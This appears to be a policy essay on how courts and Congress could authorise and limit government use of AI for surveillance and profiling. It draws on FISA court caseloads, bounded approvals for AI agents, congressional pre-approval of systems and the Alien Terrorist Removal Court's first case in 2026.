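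Courts usually test claims of presidential power with a framework from *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), in which the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that presidents have the most power when Congress has authorised their action. If Congress has said nothing, the outcome depends on the circumstances. If Congress has forbidden the action, presidential power is at its "lowest ebb", and the president wins only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control.

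The executive branch is mostly in the uncertain middle when it analyses data it already holds, because Congress has said so little about it. The decisions in the 1981 memorandum were in the same position because they concerned surveillance that Congress had not yet regulated. A statute would move the president to the weakest position if it clearly stated that its procedure was the only lawful one. It should also state that a general authorisation of military force does not create an exception, because the Bush administration argued that such an authorisation had created one.

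The president's claim would be weakest in the protest case, because the organisers have no link to a foreign power and the Supreme Court refused in the Keith case to let the president wiretap domestic groups without a judge's approval. The claim would be stronger for a suspected foreign spy ring. Congress could put domestic and foreign cases in separate parts of the law, so that the domestic rules would remain if a court struck down the foreign ones.

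Jackson's framework restrains a president only if somebody brings a case. The steel companies knew the government had taken their mills and sued, but the protest organisers would not know the government had profiled them. Notifying people who are profiled, giving outsiders access to the logs and making suppliers liable are therefore as important as the legal argument. Congress could also forbid agencies to spend money on unapproved uses, which would give auditors and payment officials a reason to object.

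### Five, 21 or 300 requests a week

No one knows how many AI requests there would be, but the searches agencies already make give some idea. Joel reports that the CIA, the NSA and the National Counterterrorism Center used 7,724 U.S. person terms in 2025 to search the contents of Section 702 messages, and that the FBI's number was slightly higher. The total is at least 15,448, or about 297 a week. Using the count of 7,413 for the FBI's reporting year, which ends in November, would give nearly the same result. The FBI's 839 sensitive queries come to about 16 a week. The table adds each weekly figure to the court's existing work and shows how long one duty judge could spend on a request in a 40-hour week.

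| What needs approval | New requests a week | Total with FISA applications | Time for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| FISA applications only | 0 | 5 (257 ÷ 52) | 8 hours |
| Sensitive FBI queries as well | 16 (839 ÷ 52) | 21 | Just under 2 hours |
| Every U.S. person term as well | 297 (15,448 ÷ 52) | 302 | 8 minutes |

The judges could handle the sensitive queries. In eight minutes, a judge could read a short justification but not question it. The actual number of requests might be lower, because agencies drop weak requests when a judge has to read them, or higher, because each search term is counted only once, however often officials search for it.

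More judges would help, and Congress has added them before, raising the number from seven to 11 in 2001. Spending half an hour on each of the 297 terms a week would take about 149 hours, or nearly four full-time judges. The court's present members serve part-time, but a government that spends billions on intelligence can afford full-time ones. The Dutch review board handles about 89 requests a week with a staff of 17. The greater danger is that a judge who has already approved 290 similar requests that week may be too bored to read the next one very closely.

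AI could also raise the number of requests far above 300. If 2,000 analysts each made one sensitive request a week, and each request took a judge half an hour, the court would need 1,000 hours of judges' time a week. Congress would have to define sensitive requests narrowly or let one approval cover a whole task.

### Agents that take thousands of steps

An AI agent is a model that works towards a goal by choosing and carrying out a series of steps. No court could approve each step. An agent that searched a database every ten seconds would make about 259,000 searches in a 30-day approval period, which is 17 times the number of U.S. person terms that all four agencies used in 2025.

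A wiretap order covers thousands of emails without a judge approving each one, but it names the account they come from. An AI agent chooses each search based on the results of the last, so a judge who approved the instruction "investigate the organisers" could not predict what the agent would search.

The judge could instead approve a task with boundaries that the software enforces. In the protest case these might be three named people, four databases, 5,000 searches and 30 days. The agent would have to stop, and the agency return to the judge, before any of the following:

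- profiling another American;
- opening a new database;
- affecting someone outside the system, for instance by adding a name to a watchlist;
- continuing with a different goal or a new version of the model.

Suppose three organisers each have 40 regular contacts. The agent could count the contacts and note what they have in common, but identify them to the analyst only by number. If contact 17 appeared to be buying explosives, the agency would apply for that person's name, but not for the other 119 names. An agency might still need approval often. Fifty agents that each needed it ten times a month would generate about 115 requests a week.

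The court's staff could check a random sample of the agent's steps afterwards. If 1 percent of the steps broke the limits, a sample of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of containing at least one violation. But a sample of that size would include a single disastrous search only about once in 860 tries. The software should therefore flag every step that reveals an American's name, and auditors should read every flagged step.

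This approach works for a task with an end, but not for an AI agent that runs permanently, searching all of an agency's data for anyone suspicious. A judge would have no named target whose case could be weighed.

### Congress as the approver

O'Keefe would have Congress decide whether a federal AI system may run at all. Congress would list "Protected Use Cases", which might include criminal investigations, domestic intelligence, prosecutions and domestic use of the military. Agencies could not use AI in these areas unless a statute specifically allowed it. O'Keefe compares this to the Posse Comitatus Act, which bars the military from enforcing domestic law unless Congress or the Constitution expressly allows it. Testing would be exempt, and so might narrow AI systems, which are unlikely to replace many civil servants.

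To deploy a system, the president would send Congress a technical description, the test results, the planned safeguards, and rules on who may use it and for what. Congress could amend the plan and then vote on it as an ordinary bill. The bill might set an expiry date, allow security fixes but not new uses, or provide that any breach of the safeguards cancels the approval.

O'Keefe models pre-approval on the Senate's power to confirm senior officials. The Senate does not vote on every clerk, but if one AI system did the work of a whole department, its design would matter as much as the choice of the department's head. Lawmakers could also use hearings to explore how a system behaves where the law is unclear, which is hard to specify in a statute.

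Under the plan, a system stays off until Congress approves it, so congressional gridlock acts as a safeguard. O'Keefe concedes that this could also cripple the government, and that Congress is poorly equipped to judge complex technology. The proposed remedy is a research office with separate staff for each party. A Congress controlled by the president's party might still approve a system well suited to persecuting the other party.

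Congress is better suited than a judge to approve systems whose capabilities are themselves dangerous. It can decide whether the government should have a system that searches everyone's records for crimes, or whether software should replace officials who might refuse an unlawful order. A judge can apply the law to such a system but should not reject it for being unwise. In 2006, the surveillance court approved the collection of nearly all Americans' phone records under a law that covered records relevant to an investigation, a decision Congress should have made openly.

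Judges are better suited than Congress to stop officials from using a permitted system against the wrong person. Congress cannot vote on every suspect, and its members are politicians who may be the target's allies or rivals. A law approving a data-merging system would not stop an analyst from later running it on a senator's opponents. For the most powerful systems, it would make sense to require both a vote in Congress on the system and a judge's approval for each sensitive use. A vote in Congress would be excessive for an ordinary chatbot that helps an analyst with a single case.

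### The Alien Terrorist Removal Court

In 1996 Congress used the surveillance court as a model for the Alien Terrorist Removal Court, which it created to deport suspected terrorists on classified evidence. The Chief Justice assigns its five judges, all of whom now also sit on the surveillance court, according to *The Alien Terrorist Removal Court's First Case* (Vladeck, 2026). As with a FISA application, a judge first decides in secret whether there is probable cause. Unlike a FISA target, the person then gets a public hearing, a lawyer and a right of appeal.

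The new court had wide support in both parties, but *The Forgotten FISA Court* (Gavoor and Belsan, 2019) notes that it had not heard a single case after 23 years. Its first came seven years later. The government had an easier option in ordinary immigration proceedings. Andrew Arthur, a former government immigration lawyer, called the court "the absolute last court of choice" in *Trump has activated a secretive court for deporting ‘alien terrorists.’* (Sneed, 2026). He said that ordinary proceedings protected secrets well enough and that using the new court would invite a constitutional challenge. The court has no authority to act until the government files an application, as its chief judge, Joan Ericksen, explains on its website. An AI court would also go unused if agencies could get the same profiles some other way.

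The first application, on 15 July 2026, concerned Nazira Haji Zada, an Afghan permanent resident in Texas whose son and son-in-law had been convicted over an attack planned for election day in 2024. The Justice Department accused her of supporting the Islamic State. Ericksen held a hearing the next day, asked how the alleged conduct fitted the sections of the law the government relied on, and sent its lawyers away for "more thoughtful consideration". Vladeck took this as a sign that the court would not be a rubber stamp, though he still thinks Congress should abolish or substantially reform it.

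The court's launch was hasty, with its website appearing late on a Friday evening, two days after the application (Beck, 2026). In August the court cancelled a hearing on Haji Zada's release amid a dispute over how the government was handling classified evidence, according to George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026). The court had no settled practice for such disputes because it had gone thirty years without a case. A new AI court could avoid some of these problems by practicing on invented requests before the law took effect.

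Haji Zada's lawyers argued that the use of secret evidence violated her right to due process, but no court ruled on the argument before she gave up her permanent residence and agreed to leave. The government announced her deportation on 11 September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Afghan woman whose case was the first for a long-dormant court* (2026). Her lawyers said that she had not endorsed the court by consenting. Any constitutional challenge must now wait for another case, and the government will choose when to bring one. Under an AI law, the government would also choose the first request, and could withdraw it if the judges seemed likely to rule against the government. If the law gave an opposing lawyer the right to appeal approvals, that lawyer could bring the legal questions to a higher court sooner.
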